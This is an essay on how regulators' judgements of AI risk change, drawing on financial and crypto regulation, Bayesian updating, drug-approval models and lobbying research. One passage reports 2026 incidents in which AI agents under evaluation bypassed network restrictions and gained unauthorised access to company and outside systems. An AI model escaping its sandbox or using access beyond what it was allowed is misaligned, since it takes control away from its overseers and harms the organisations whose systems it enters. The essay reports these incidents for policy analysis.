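# How regulators' judgements of AI risk change: learning, lobbying and the lessons of fintech and crypto

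## Regulators, risk judgements and why finance is compared with AI

Governments that oversee a new technology have to judge how dangerous it is, usually before much has gone wrong, and they revise that judgement over the years. They revise it partly because of experience, and perhaps partly because of the companies, which meet the officials, supply many of the facts and have money at stake in the answer. The worry about companies' influence is old. On 28 December 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who would soon become US attorney general, wrote to the railroad president Charles E. Perkins about the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress had created five years earlier to supervise the railroads. Olney advised Perkins against seeking repeal of the law that created the commission. He argued that it satisfied the public's demand for supervision of the railroads, while the courts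 had left that supervision "almost entirely nominal". He also expected the commission to incline more to "the business and railroad view of things" as it grew older.

Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads controlled the commission. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that it is only a prediction, by an observer who may have had an interest in the matter. It contains no direct evidence that the commission came to share the railroads' view. They compare such evidence to a quarrel between a father and son a few days before the father's murder, which would make the son a suspect but would not be enough to convict him.

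Olney also did not explain in his letter why a commission's view would move closer to the railroads' over time. After watching the railroads through ten years of good times and bad, a commission may have found that some of its early fears were overblown. It may also have been swayed by spending those years in the company of railroad managers.

### What changes when a regulator "changes its mind"

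The phrase conflates four things. A risk assessment is an official body's judgement of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. A rule is a binding requirement or permission. An enforcement decision is a choice about whether to sue a particular firm, settle with it or drop the case. Stance is broader: it is how strict or lenient the regulator is across its rules, enforcement and public statements.

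On 10 January 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the securities markets, approved a set of requests from stock exchanges to list funds that hold bitcoin directly. It had turned down more than 20 similar requests between 2018 and March 2023. The asset manager Grayscale challenged one of those refusals, and a federal appeals court held that the SEC had failed to explain it adequately. In his *Statement on the Approval of Spot Bitcoin Exchange-Traded Products*, issued the same day as the approval, the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, still described bitcoin as a speculative, volatile asset that criminals use for ransomware and money laundering. He added that the approval signalled nothing about other crypto-assets, and that most crypto trading platforms were breaking the law. Outsiders could easily have misread the approval as a sign that Gensler now thought bitcoin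 safe, because they can see rules and lawsuits much more readily than the judgements behind them.

### Four causes of change

Regulatory learning is a change in risk assessment that the evidence justifies, in whichever direction the evidence points. A regulator that discovers a product to be worse than it thought has learned as much as one that relaxes. Industry-driven drift is a change in risk assessment that comes from influence and that the evidence does not justify. Both parts of the definition are needed. Firms often hold true and relevant facts, and an official who changes course after seeing them has learned something, even if a lobbyist brought the file. An unjustified change with no influence behind it is an ordinary mistake. (Regulatory capture is a narrower charge than drift, since it requires an industry to turn regulation to its own ends repeatedly and on purpose.)

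Political direction and court rulings can change a regulator's stance without changing its assessment of the risk. Under political direction, elected leaders or their appointees impose the change, whatever the agency thinks of the danger. In February 2025, a month after a new administration took office, the SEC dropped its lawsuit against Coinbase, the most prominent US crypto exchange. The SEC (2025) said the dismissal would help it reform its approach to the industry and did not rest "on any assessment of the merits of the claims". Weiss and Schwartz (2025) in *Fortune* counted the decision among a series of wins for the crypto industry under President Trump. The Grayscale judgment had a similar effect, as the SEC changed what it allowed after the judges faulted its reasoning.

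In practice the causes mix. A company that cannot persuade an agency may have more success persuading the politicians who appoint the agency's head, and industry influence then reaches the agency as political direction.

Regulators' judgements can drift towards an exaggerated view of the danger as well as towards leniency, the direction people usually picture, because strict rules sometimes suit the firms already in the market. Carpenter and Moss discuss US workplace limits on cotton dust. The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed in 1992 that large firms had stopped asking for changes to the limits once they had paid to comply, and he presumed that the cost of compliance was now keeping newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss consider this inference hasty, because inertia, public support or the difficulty of changing US law could have kept the limits in place just as well.

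*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies the suspicion to technology companies, arguing that platforms and app makers that call for regulation often help to shape it and can end up with laws that hold back their competitors. AI developers are open to the same charge, since the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for regulation, according to a Lawfare proposal for a new AI regulator. A company may sincerely believe its own warnings and still profit from them, so its call for strict rules, like Olney's letter, is inconclusive evidence.

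### The technologies and the bodies that judge them

Fintech, as Amaral explains in *Digitalisation in finance*, is the umbrella term for digital innovation in finance. It includes payment apps, online lending and automated investment advice. Crypto-assets, of which bitcoin is the best known, are digital tokens whose ownership is recorded on a shared ledger by a network of computers rather than by a bank. Stablecoins are crypto-assets whose issuers try to hold each token at a fixed value, usually one dollar, typically by keeping reserves of cash and government debt. If holders doubt the reserves and all ask for their money at once, the result resembles a bank run.

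A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) say that such systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that five to ten US firms make them. The dangers Ball and Ramakrishnan list include large-scale cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and systems that deceive their own developers. They describe considerable uncertainty and disagreement about how to measure these dangers and when they will arise.

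Several kinds of public body judge AI risk, with very different powers. Regulators can demand information from firms and penalise them, as the European Commission can with providers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Testing institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, examine models and report what they find, but cannot order a company to do anything. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) finds that institutes are better placed to work with companies when they leave regulation to other agencies. It concedes that this voluntary relationship may reduce support for binding rules.

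Ministries and central banks also judge AI risk, sometimes on the companies' own evidence. On 7 April 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called in the chief executives of five major banks to brief them on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. The risk assessment they passed on began with Anthropic. According to Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, the company had found in internal tests that the model could discover software vulnerabilities faster and on a larger scale than any existing tool, and had declined to release it to the public.

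### Why finance is a useful comparison

One reason for comparing AI with finance is that risks in both can change quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight through a failure in its own processes, whereas a drug takes years to develop and, once it has left the factory, does not normally become more dangerous because of something its maker does. US law accordingly regulates many financial institutions as firms and drugs as products, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers belong in the same category as banks. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) compares AI with finance for a similar reason: a new model arrives every few months and can make earlier risk calculations obsolete, whereas the technology in a nuclear power plant hardly changes from year to year.

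Financial firms also know more than the officials who oversee them. In *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, Paech (2026) writes that before 2008 a "shadow banking" sector of some $60 trillion did the work of banks almost unseen by regulators. When its short-term funding froze, the losses spread through money-market funds that held trillions more. Paech sees the same gap in knowledge in AI, where supervisors must oversee systems even though companies disclose how they work partially, late or not at all.

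Bank supervisors have long addressed this problem by reading internal documents, interviewing employees at every level and requiring changes when they see a worrying pattern. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, recommends the same for AI companies, but accepts that supervisors can become too deferential to the industry, especially when it pays much better than the government does. Olney had expected the railroad commission to become similarly deferential.

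Finally, finance has a long public record of booms and failures, so outsiders can compare what supervisors believed beforehand with what happened. In the spring of 2023 regulators closed First Republic, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, the second, third and fourth largest bank failures in US history by nominal assets (Tarullo 2026, *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*). Paech finds some evidence of learning here, because the authorities had improvised when Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008 but handled Silicon Valley Bank with procedures they had prepared in advance. Still, three such failures in one spring suggest that supervisors had made less progress in noticing that a bank is about to fail than in winding up one that has failed.

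### Where the comparison is weak

Even those who borrow from finance tend to qualify the comparison. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which adapts the buffers and early warnings of post-2008 bank regulation to AI, claims only a structural similarity and asks for "explicit translation" between the fields. Financial history is better evidence about how officials behave towards the firms they oversee than about how dangerous AI is.

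The largest difference between finance and AI is how much data regulators have on harm. Borrowers default every day, so a bank supervisor can compare actual losses with the forecast. Carpenter (2024) uses drug regulation to illustrate this kind of knowledge in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft. Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration know which injuries to look for, such as liver damage, and have established statistics on how likely they are. Nobody has a comparable list of harms for frontier AI, let alone their probabilities, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty.

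The contrast between finance and AI is smaller for the worst events than their everyday statistics suggest, since everyday loan losses did not prepare supervisors for the 2008 financial crisis. Kolt (2024) lists that crisis, the COVID-19 pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine as examples of high-impact shocks, and adds "algorithmic black swans" caused by unsafe AI.

Wills describes many of the most serious AI risks as speculative, which needs some qualification after the summer of 2026. Between May and July, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Anthropic then scanned roughly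 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three incidents, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Regulators can learn from such events, but there are still few of them, and in Anthropic's case the company did the searching. A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly also warned that stopping the OpenAI incident offers no assurance about more capable systems.

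Some AI harms may also be impossible to undo. When a bank fails, a government can repay the depositors, and supervisors can correct their assessment for next time. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over an irreversible decision is meaningful only if someone can intervene before its consequences become permanent. A regulator facing such decisions cannot wait for losses to show that its assessment was wrong. Carpenter suggests that AI policies may be easier to reverse than policies in other fields, so governments could risk experimenting with them. But reversing a policy helps much less when the rule was too lax than when it was too strict, because the harm it allowed may be permanent.

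In Paech's account, financial supervisors had another advantage after 2008 because they could agree on stability as their goal. Digital regulators have to weigh privacy, competition, free expression and innovation against one another, and governments rank these differently. Without an agreed goal, it is harder to tell whether a regulator that has softened its stance has neglected its task or changed its priorities.

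Frontier AI has few developers, which makes some parts of regulation easier and others harder. Carpenter expects a licensing system to be more workable with few producers, and a regulator can more easily keep a dedicated team on each of ten firms than on each of several thousand banks. But five to ten AI developers are too few for researchers to compare strict supervisors with lenient ones, as they can with thousands of banks. Each developer also holds a large share of the expertise an AI regulator depends on, and of the jobs the regulator's staff might take next. The developers are not fully separate sources of advice either, because every major frontier laboratory except Elon Musk's xAI belongs to the same industry forum, according to Lawfare.

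## How a regulator learns about an uncertain danger

Recognising when a regulator is learning requires a standard for how much a piece of evidence should change the regulator's assessment of a risk. Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief after an observation, provides one.

### What a quiet decade is worth

Suppose a regulator thinks a new technology is either dangerous, with a 5% chance of causing a disaster in any year, or fairly safe, with a 0.1% chance. The regulator initially gives the first possibility a probability of 10% and the second 90%. To update these probabilities with Bayes' rule, it multiplies each one by the chance of what happened next if that possibility were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

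Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a technology is dangerous, with a 5% risk of disaster each year, and a 90% chance that it is fairly safe, with a yearly risk of 0.1%. The probability of ten years without a disaster is 0.95^10, or about 60%, if the technology is dangerous, and 0.999^10, or about 99%, if it is fairly safe. After ten such years, the regulator's estimate of the chance that the technology is dangerous should fall from 10% to (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.99), or about 6.3%. If a disaster had struck in the first year instead, the estimate should have risen to (0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.001), or about 85%.

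| What the regulator observes | Belief that the technology is dangerous | Chance of a disaster in the following year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 0.59% |
| One quiet year | 9.6% | 0.57% |
| Ten quiet years | 6.3% | 0.41% |
| Fifty quiet years | 0.9% | 0.14% |
| A disaster in the first year | 85% | 4.3% |
| A disaster, then ten quiet years | 77% | 3.9% |

Quiet years are weak evidence of safety because they are likely under both possibilities. Each one multiplies the odds of danger by about 0.95, whereas a disaster multiplies them by 50, so it takes about 78 quiet years to offset one disaster. Quiet years therefore justify only a gradual and limited reduction in concern. Ten of them cut the chance of a disaster in the following year by a little under a third, and no number of them can take it below 0.1%, the rate for the safer possibility. If an agency lowers its estimate by nine-tenths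 after a calm decade, the calm alone does not explain the change. The agency may have better evidence, or something other than evidence may have influenced it.

The starting figure of 10% is a judgement, and there are no accident statistics for frontier AI to support it. An official who began at 50% would still be at 38% after the same ten years. Bayes' rule does not determine which starting point is right, but both officials reduce their odds by the same proportion if they follow it. An outsider can therefore sometimes judge a revision without agreeing with the belief it started from.

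The result also depends on the danger being rare. If a dangerous technology had a 30% yearly chance of disaster, ten years without one would cut the regulator's estimate of the probability that the technology is dangerous from 10% to 0.3%. Experience can therefore quickly reassure a regulator about frequent harms, such as loan defaults, and still reveal little about catastrophes.

When a danger is rare, a regulator learns more from testing for it than from waiting. Suppose a test detects a dangerous technology 80% of the time and raises a false alarm about a safe one 5% of the time. One clean result would lower the probability that the technology is dangerous from 10% to 2.3%, as much as about 31 years without an incident would. The 2.3% figure holds only if the regulator also hears about the tests that firms failed, which selective disclosure can prevent. The calculation for those years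 also assumes that the technology stays the same, whereas frontier AI developers keep replacing their models.

### Why a careful regulator waits

A regulator can use Bayes' rule to work out what to believe, but not when to act. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) addresses both questions in a model of an agency that approves products, with the US Food and Drug Administration as the main example.

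The agency reviews a new drug whose danger, μ, is the number of patients it would harm in each unit of time. During the trials the agency observes the accumulated harm:

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

The first term is the harm that the drug's true danger would produce by time t. The second is noise, where z(t) is a random number with mean zero and variance t, and σ sets how noisy the trials are. Harm from the true danger grows in proportion to time, while the noise grows only with the square root of time, so a longer review shows the danger more clearly.

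Before the trials, the agency knows only that the danger of such drugs has a mean of m and a variance of s. After time t, with observed harm x, its Bayesian estimate is:

μ̂ = (m/s + x/σ²) / (1/s + t/σ²)

This is a weighted average of the general figure and the harm rate in the trials. The remaining uncertainty is the variance S(t) = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²). Suppose drugs of this kind harm ten patients a month on average, with s = 4 and σ² = 16. If a new drug harms 20 patients in four months, or five a month, the estimate falls only halfway towards five, to 7.5, and the variance falls from 4 to 2. Another four months at the same rate lower the estimate to 6.7 and the variance to 1.3, so the agency learns less from each month than from the one before.

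Approval brings the agency a political payoff, A, which grows with the number of patients who want the drug and with how well they organise. It also risks the agency's reputation for protecting the public. Carpenter treats damage to that reputation as irreversible. Even if the agency recalled a harmful drug, observers would already have concluded that it had made a bad decision.

If the agency knew μ exactly, it would approve whenever μ was below δA, where δ is the rate at which it discounts the future. Because it does not know μ, waiting has a value, much as holding a financial option does: further data may reveal a danger that the agency could not undo after approval. It therefore approves only when its estimate falls to a stricter threshold:

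η(t) = δA − [S(t)² / 2σ²] × F″

Here F is the value of the agency's position while the review is open. F″ is the curvature of that value as the estimated danger changes, and it reflects how much the agency gains from the chance that its estimate will still change. In the example, if δA is 8, an estimate of 7.5 after four months passes a simple cost-benefit test, but the agency may still wait. As the data accumulate, S(t) shrinks and the threshold rises towards 8.

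Carpenter's agency almost never approves a product at the start of a review. It never approves some products at all, even though the model gives it no power to reject them, because their estimated danger never falls far enough. The moving threshold also means that a real regulator can properly become more willing to approve a product while its central estimate of the danger stays the same, because it has become surer of that estimate.

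### Why familiar firms get faster approval

Carpenter next adds a danger specific to each firm, reflecting, for instance, how carefully it manufactures. The agency cannot see this directly but learns about it from every application the firm submits. It is therefore uncertain mainly about the product when an established firm applies, but about both the product and the company when a newcomer does. The agency has less to gain from waiting when it is less uncertain, so the threshold is higher for established firms and their approvals come sooner.

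The agency in this model favours no firm and does not dislike uncertainty for its own sake, and the firms may be equally safe. A familiar firm with a worse-than-average safety record can even be approved before an unknown firm whose drug produced identical trial data, but only if the record is not too bad and approval comes early enough in the review.

The first firm to treat a disease has a further advantage. Carpenter assumes that patients press for approval while they have no treatment and stop once they have one. If a first drug cures 60% of 100,000 patients, an equally good second drug can cure only 24,000 of the remaining 40,000, so the agency has less reason to hurry. AIDS activists crowded the agency's headquarters while it was reviewing the drug ddI, but they took their protest about the high price of another drug, AZT, to the New York Stock Exchange. This pattern favours larger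 companies if they tend to enter new fields first.

Carpenter cites research by Olson on drugs approved between 1990 and 1992, which found shorter approval times for firms with more employees, more research spending and more applications. Carpenter's neutral agency would produce this pattern, even though it looks like capture if we follow the economist George Stigler's advice to infer a regulation's purpose from its actual effects. Favourable treatment of established firms therefore neither proves capture nor rules it out, and Carpenter shows that political clout and early entry can reinforce each other.

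The two explanations lead to different predictions. If familiarity explains the advantage of large firms, that advantage should shrink or vanish once researchers account for how many products each firm has submitted before, and a firm's safety record should affect its approval times. The advantage of being first should also depend on how well patients organise, whereas capture theory predicts that it depends on how well producers organise.

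Familiarity reduces the agency's uncertainty about a firm without making the firm any safer. The model can therefore justify faster decisions about a well-known company, but it can justify a lower estimate of danger only if the company's own record supports one. A licensing regulator would soon be familiar with all of the few frontier AI developers, and a newcomer might then wait longest for a decision even if nobody had lobbied for the delay.

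Some of the model's assumptions are weak. Firms choose which products to submit, but the model takes the flow of applications as given. Carpenter replies that uncertainty would remain even so, because if firms submitted only good products, the agency would stop checking and firms would then submit bad ones. The model also assumes that the agency keeps everything it learns, although departing officials take knowledge of firms with them.

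The most important assumption for the question of influence is that each contact with a firm makes the agency's estimate more precise. Carpenter concedes that the familiarity result may fail if a first impression biases all later judgements. To an outsider, an official who interprets a company's later data favourably because he has come to trust it could look just like one who has learned.

### Learning by scaling up and learning by waiting

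Carpenter's agency learns about a product before allowing its release. With many technologies, though, some of the most useful evidence appears only once people use them widely. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing, in which developing or deploying a technology at a larger scale reveals its effects, from learning by waiting, in which the effects emerge over time at a fixed scale. Scaling up risks irreversible harm, while waiting delays the benefits. The two kinds of learning can also depend on each other, since some side effects of a technology at large scale may take time to appear.

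Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, concentrated on learning by doing. In their model, a firm develops a technology that is either beneficial or harmful, and privately learns which. For any given belief about the technology, the firm wants to develop it at least as far as the public would. The regulator does not know what the firm will learn or how quickly, so it looks for the policy with the best worst-case result. Under one such policy, the firm pays a fixed fee and can then develop the technology without further charge up to a hard quota.

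Below the quota the firm responds freely to what it learns. If it becomes worried enough to stop, the public would also want it to stop, because the firm is keener to continue than the public is. But while no disaster occurs, the firm may become just confident enough to continue when the public, holding the same belief, would stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this "weak optimism", and long quiet periods produce it. They show that without a quota the public's worst-case losses can be unlimited, even if the firm dislikes risk. A tax at a constant rate leaves the same kind of worst case, but a tax that rises steeply enough can have the same effect as a quota.

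The regulator also learns, so it should loosen the quota as it becomes more confident and tighten it as it becomes more worried. A firm's growing confidence does not justify changing the quota unless the regulator has seen evidence that changes its own mind. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare this arrangement to a regulatory sandbox, in which firms test new products on a limited scale under supervision.

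Adding the passage of time turns the quota into what the 2026 paper calls an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may have scaled up by each date. The regulator sets the cap where it would stop if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. The firm may expand more slowly without penalty, and will do so when it sees value in staying small in case bad news arrives. Because the firm is keener to expand than the public is, its caution also serves the public.

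Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives the best worst-case guarantee whatever extra information the firm has. They also prove that, when the number of technology levels is finite, it is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. The second property would help an agency under pressure, since firms can more easily get a limit removed by lobbying if the agency itself has come to regret it.

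These results hold only if scaling up is irreversible. If a regulator could let a firm expand, watch what happened and then undo any harm, it would have less reason to hold the firm back. The firm must also be more eager to expand than the regulator. A vaccine maker that earns little of its vaccine's social benefit may stop too soon, and a cap doesn't prevent that. The regulator must be able to measure the technology's scale and enforce the limit, but Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open how it would do so and who should set the limit. Finally, a regulator that knew roughly what the firm was likely to learn might do better with a looser rule than the one designed for the worst case.

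Koh and Sanguanmoo consider the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling has taught people a great deal. The point about harm is the weaker one. In the example of the two possibilities, three quiet years lower the belief in danger only from 10% to 8.7%. The years since the letter may also have been less quiet than they looked. The latest version of the paper is dated 2 June 2026, before the July audit at OpenAI established what the company's AI agents had been doing.

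### How real officials revise their beliefs

Experiments have measured how closely officials follow Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs, though mostly beliefs about the benefits of public programmes rather than the dangers of a technology. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) surveyed 400 people, recruited mainly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, and analysed the answers of 378. About a fifth of the 400 were policymakers, such as programme officers in government agencies, and the rest were aid staff and researchers.

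Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of hypothetical cash-transfer and school-meals programmes on school enrolment. They then saw invented study results that were, at random, better or worse than they had expected. The results came with narrow margins of error, wide ones or none. Participants then assigned their probabilities again.

Vivalt and Coville used the two sets of answers to calculate how much weight each person gave the new evidence, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it fully. People gave good news about 0.17 more weight than bad news. This estimate is rough because nearly half the answers implied a weight below 0 or above 1. When the researchers excluded those answers, the gap shrank to about 0.08 and was no longer statistically significant.

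Participants also seemed to pay too little attention to the margins of error, though this was statistically significant in only one of three tests. In a simulation with both biases, a typical participant who had read six studies would estimate a programme's effect to be about 9% larger than a Bayesian with the same starting beliefs would. The participant's 95% range for the true effect would be 31% too narrow. Policymakers knew less about the programmes than researchers did, but started out more optimistic and more certain. The two groups did not differ clearly in their biases.

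If regulators give more weight to good news than to bad, and treat reassuring results about a technology as good news, they would soften too quickly. Laboratory studies disagree about how general this asymmetry is. *Belief updating* reports an experiment on financial decisions that found no asymmetry and revisions close to Bayes' rule, whereas Kozakiewicz (2024), in *Belief-Based Utility and Signal Interpretation*, found a strong one.

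People can also give too much weight to bad news. In a study summarised in The Living Library's *How people update beliefs about climate change*, people who firmly believed in man-made climate change and favoured an international agreement revised their beliefs far more after unexpectedly bad news than after unexpectedly good news. Officials who joined an agency because they feared a technology might make the same mistake.

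Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in experiments, sports betting and financial markets that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. A quiet year is weak evidence about a rare disaster, and a disaster is strong evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator counted each quiet year as two and gave a disaster half its proper weight on a logarithmic scale. Ten quiet years would then lower its 10% belief to 3.9% instead of 6.3%, and a disaster in the first year would raise it to only 44% instead of 85%. The regulator would be too lenient in both cases, even without any influence from industry.

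Officials may also respond too little to the size of an effect. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, found that US officials valued a programme only about 3.3% more when its impact was 10% greater. The survey covered 192 federal employees at 22 agencies, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*. Showing programmes side by side, or converting their effects into a single measure, raised the 3.3% figure by about 2 percentage points. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* reports that employees who reported more experience with evaluation were no more sensitive to impact. If the finding carries over to dangers, an agency might react similarly to a harm affecting thousands of people and one affecting millions.

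Officials want evidence and often act on it. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2020) found that Brazilian mayors and other municipal officials would pay their own money to learn the results of evaluations, and that they changed their beliefs afterwards.

Disappointing results can change officials' expectations too. Briscese and List (2024), in *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, first tested whether payments of up to $100 would persuade Illinois residents to open college savings accounts. In a pilot with 7,500 people, only four opened one. The researchers then asked 143 state officials, many of whom worked on such programmes, to predict the pilot's outcome, and showed the true result to a randomly chosen group. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, the officials who saw it overwhelmingly expected the full trial to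 find no effect either, while the others mostly kept to their earlier expectations. The forecast of no effect was right, as only 21 of the 150,000 people in the full trial opened an account.

However, the officials who had seen the disappointing result also showed less demand for experiments in general. One failed programme is weak evidence about whether testing is worthwhile, and when a danger is rare, a regulator can learn as much from a good test as from decades without an incident. A regulator whose demand for tests fell in this way would rely more on the evidence that companies chose to give it.

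## What happens when the industry supplies the evidence

Regulators who run few tests of their own depend on companies for facts, and supplying facts is a large part of lobbying. Money matters less than people often assume. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) reviewed research on the US Congress at a time when interest groups were spending over a billion dollars a year on lobbying, more than they spent on congressional campaigns. The median contribution from a group's campaign fund was well under $1,000, and the evidence that such sums buy votes was mixed at best. Campaign money is even less useful to regulators, who do not stand for election, but they need data to write rules and defend them in court.

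Much of the data regulators need exists only inside the industry. Reiss (2014) argues that firms share such information more readily with a friendly regulator, so critics who call every close relationship "capture" overlook what the public gains from it. But firms also choose what to share.

### Three passes out of five

Selective disclosure means showing a regulator favourable results and withholding the others. Every result the firm shows may be genuine.

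Suppose a safe AI system passes each of a series of independent tests with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.6. The regulator initially gives each possibility a 50% chance. The firm runs five tests and shows the regulator three passes. If the regulator thinks the firm ran only three tests, it compares the chance that a safe system would pass all three (0.9³, or 73%) with the chance that an unsafe one would (0.6³, or 22%). By Bayes' rule, its belief that the system is safe rises to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.22), or 77%.

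A regulator who knows that the firm ran five tests and would have shown any three passes must instead consider how likely the firm was to get at least three passes out of five. That probability is 99% for a safe system and 68% for an unsafe one, so the regulator's belief that the system is safe should rise only to 59%.

| What the regulator knows | Chance if the system is safe | Chance if it is unsafe | Belief that it is safe |
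|---|---|---|---|
| The firm ran three tests and passed all three | 73% | 22% | 77% |
| It ran five and would show any three passes | 99% | 68% | 59% |
| It ran ten and would show any three passes | Almost 100% | 99% | 50% |
| It ran five and passed exactly three | 7% | 35% | 17% |
| It ran five and passed exactly four | 33% | 26% | 56% |
| It ran five and passed all five | 59% | 8% | 88% |

The firm's three passes raise the trusting regulator's confidence that the system is safe from 50% to 77%. The evidence justifies a rise to 59%, which is regulatory learning, and the rest is drift. If many firms behaved this way, 41% of the systems they presented with three passes would be unsafe, while the trusting regulator would expect 23%.

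Knowing how many tests the firm ran helps the regulator a great deal. If the firm was allowed to show more than three passes but showed only three, the regulator should suspect that the other two tests were failures, which would lower its belief to 17%. If the regulator doesn't know the number, it cannot infer this, and the firm can keep testing until it has three passes. If the firm had to disclose all results, the regulator would not need to guess.

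### When suspicion blocks good proposals

A regulator that accounts for selection may instead become too strict. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) models a proposer who knows several workable policies and presents one to a responder, who approves or rejects it. The proposer could be a firm and the responder a regulator.

In the paper's worked example, each policy is worth x to the firm and 2 − x to the regulator, so both gain if x is below 2. The values of x follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so a policy picked at random benefits both about 86% of the time. If the regulator can never evaluate what it receives, the firm always proposes its own favourite. With three policies to choose from, the favourite's average x is 1.83, so the regulator still gains on average by approving it. With four, the average rises to 2.08, so the regulator would lose on average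 and should refuse everything.

Now suppose the firm has eight policies and the regulator has a one-in-four chance of being able to evaluate the proposal. If the regulator approved everything it could not evaluate, the firm would propose its favourite policy whenever that was worth over a third more to it than the best policy for both sides. If the regulator refused everything it could not evaluate, the firm would propose a policy good for both sides whenever it had one, so refusal would be a mistake. In the only equilibrium, the regulator approves about 17% of the proposals it cannot evaluate, and the firm proposes its favourite only when that is worth at least about three times as much to it as the best policy for both sides.

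About 84% of proposals in this equilibrium would benefit both sides, but only 34% win approval. Picking a policy at random would raise the firm's average benefit from 0.58 to 0.90 and the regulator's from 0.1 to 1.03. By analogy, a company with a safe product may gain from letting somebody else choose which tests to run. Ali and colleagues also think their model explains why industry groups work hard to educate regulators. Educated regulators are better at spotting self-serving proposals, but they also approve more of the good ones.

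The firm in the basic model makes only one proposal. Real companies deal with the same agency for years and have a reputation to protect, so they should be more careful about what they propose, and the agency should be less suspicious of them.

### Helping officials who already agree

Both the test example and the cherry-picking model treat lobbying as an attempt to influence an undecided decision-maker. Studies of Congress show that lobbyists spend most of their time with their allies, avoid their opponents and seldom approach the undecided. This is equally hard to explain whether lobbying is persuasion or an exchange of money for votes.

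Hall and Deardorff offer a third account, in which lobbying is a subsidy. A legislator wants to make progress on several issues but has limited staff and time. A lobbyist who specialises in one of them can provide research, draft amendments and intelligence about how colleagues will vote. This help lets the legislator do more on that issue without changing the legislator's views, which economists would describe as a shift in the budget line rather than in preferences.

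The form of a lobbyist's help affects how much of it goes to the lobbyist's issue. Suppose a legislator's office has 100 hours and spends a fifth of its time on that issue. If the lobbyist takes over ten hours of work that the staff would have done anyway, the office in effect has 110 hours. It spends 22 of them on the issue, so eight of the ten added hours go to unrelated matters. If the lobbyist instead adds an hour for every hour the staff spend on the issue, the same 20 hours of staff time produce 40 hours of work on it. Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying resembles this second arrangement, a matching grant, because a lobbyist can achieve little in Congress without a legislator who also works on the issue.

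The theory predicts that lobbyists will give the most help to their strongest and most productive allies. It also explains why legislators welcome public-interest groups that have no money to give, since those groups can still supply research.

Hall and Deardorff wrote about legislators, who have more freedom than regulators to choose their subjects or ignore their critics. Where the theory applies to regulators, an agency's risk assessment could change without any official changing their mind. For example, one team at an agency might worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks while another considers the danger small. If a company gives data, engineers' time and draft text only to the second team, it will help that team produce more and better papers, and the agency's overall judgement may shift towards that team's view. Surveys of how individual officials update their beliefs, such as Vivalt and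 Coville's, would not detect this shift.

In Hall and Deardorff's account, lobbyists rarely deceive outright, because those with a reputation for lying, or even for dissembling, lose access. Omission is less risky, because an official who is shown three passed tests, for example, may never learn that two others were run.

### Too much information

A firm can also gain influence by giving a regulator more information than the regulator can absorb. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, Wagner (2010) uses "information capture" to mean using excessive information, and the burden it places on others, to gain control over a regulator's decisions. Her main examples are US rules on pollution and toxic substances. The term can also cover influence gained by selecting information.

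US agencies usually make rules by publishing a proposal, inviting comments from anyone and issuing a final version. By law, they must consider everything they receive. Comments have no length limit, unlike appeal briefs in court, and senders bear none of the agency's burden of reading them. Firms also send letters and follow-up memos, call and meet with agency staff, and may threaten to sue if the agency overlooks a point.

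Environmental and consumer groups also have to read this material to respond. As it grows longer and more technical, taking part requires more resources, and the groups find it harder to explain to donors why the issue matters. Some drop out, so the agency loses participants who would have challenged weak claims and identified the important issues. Most of the remaining comments and litigation threats then come from industry.

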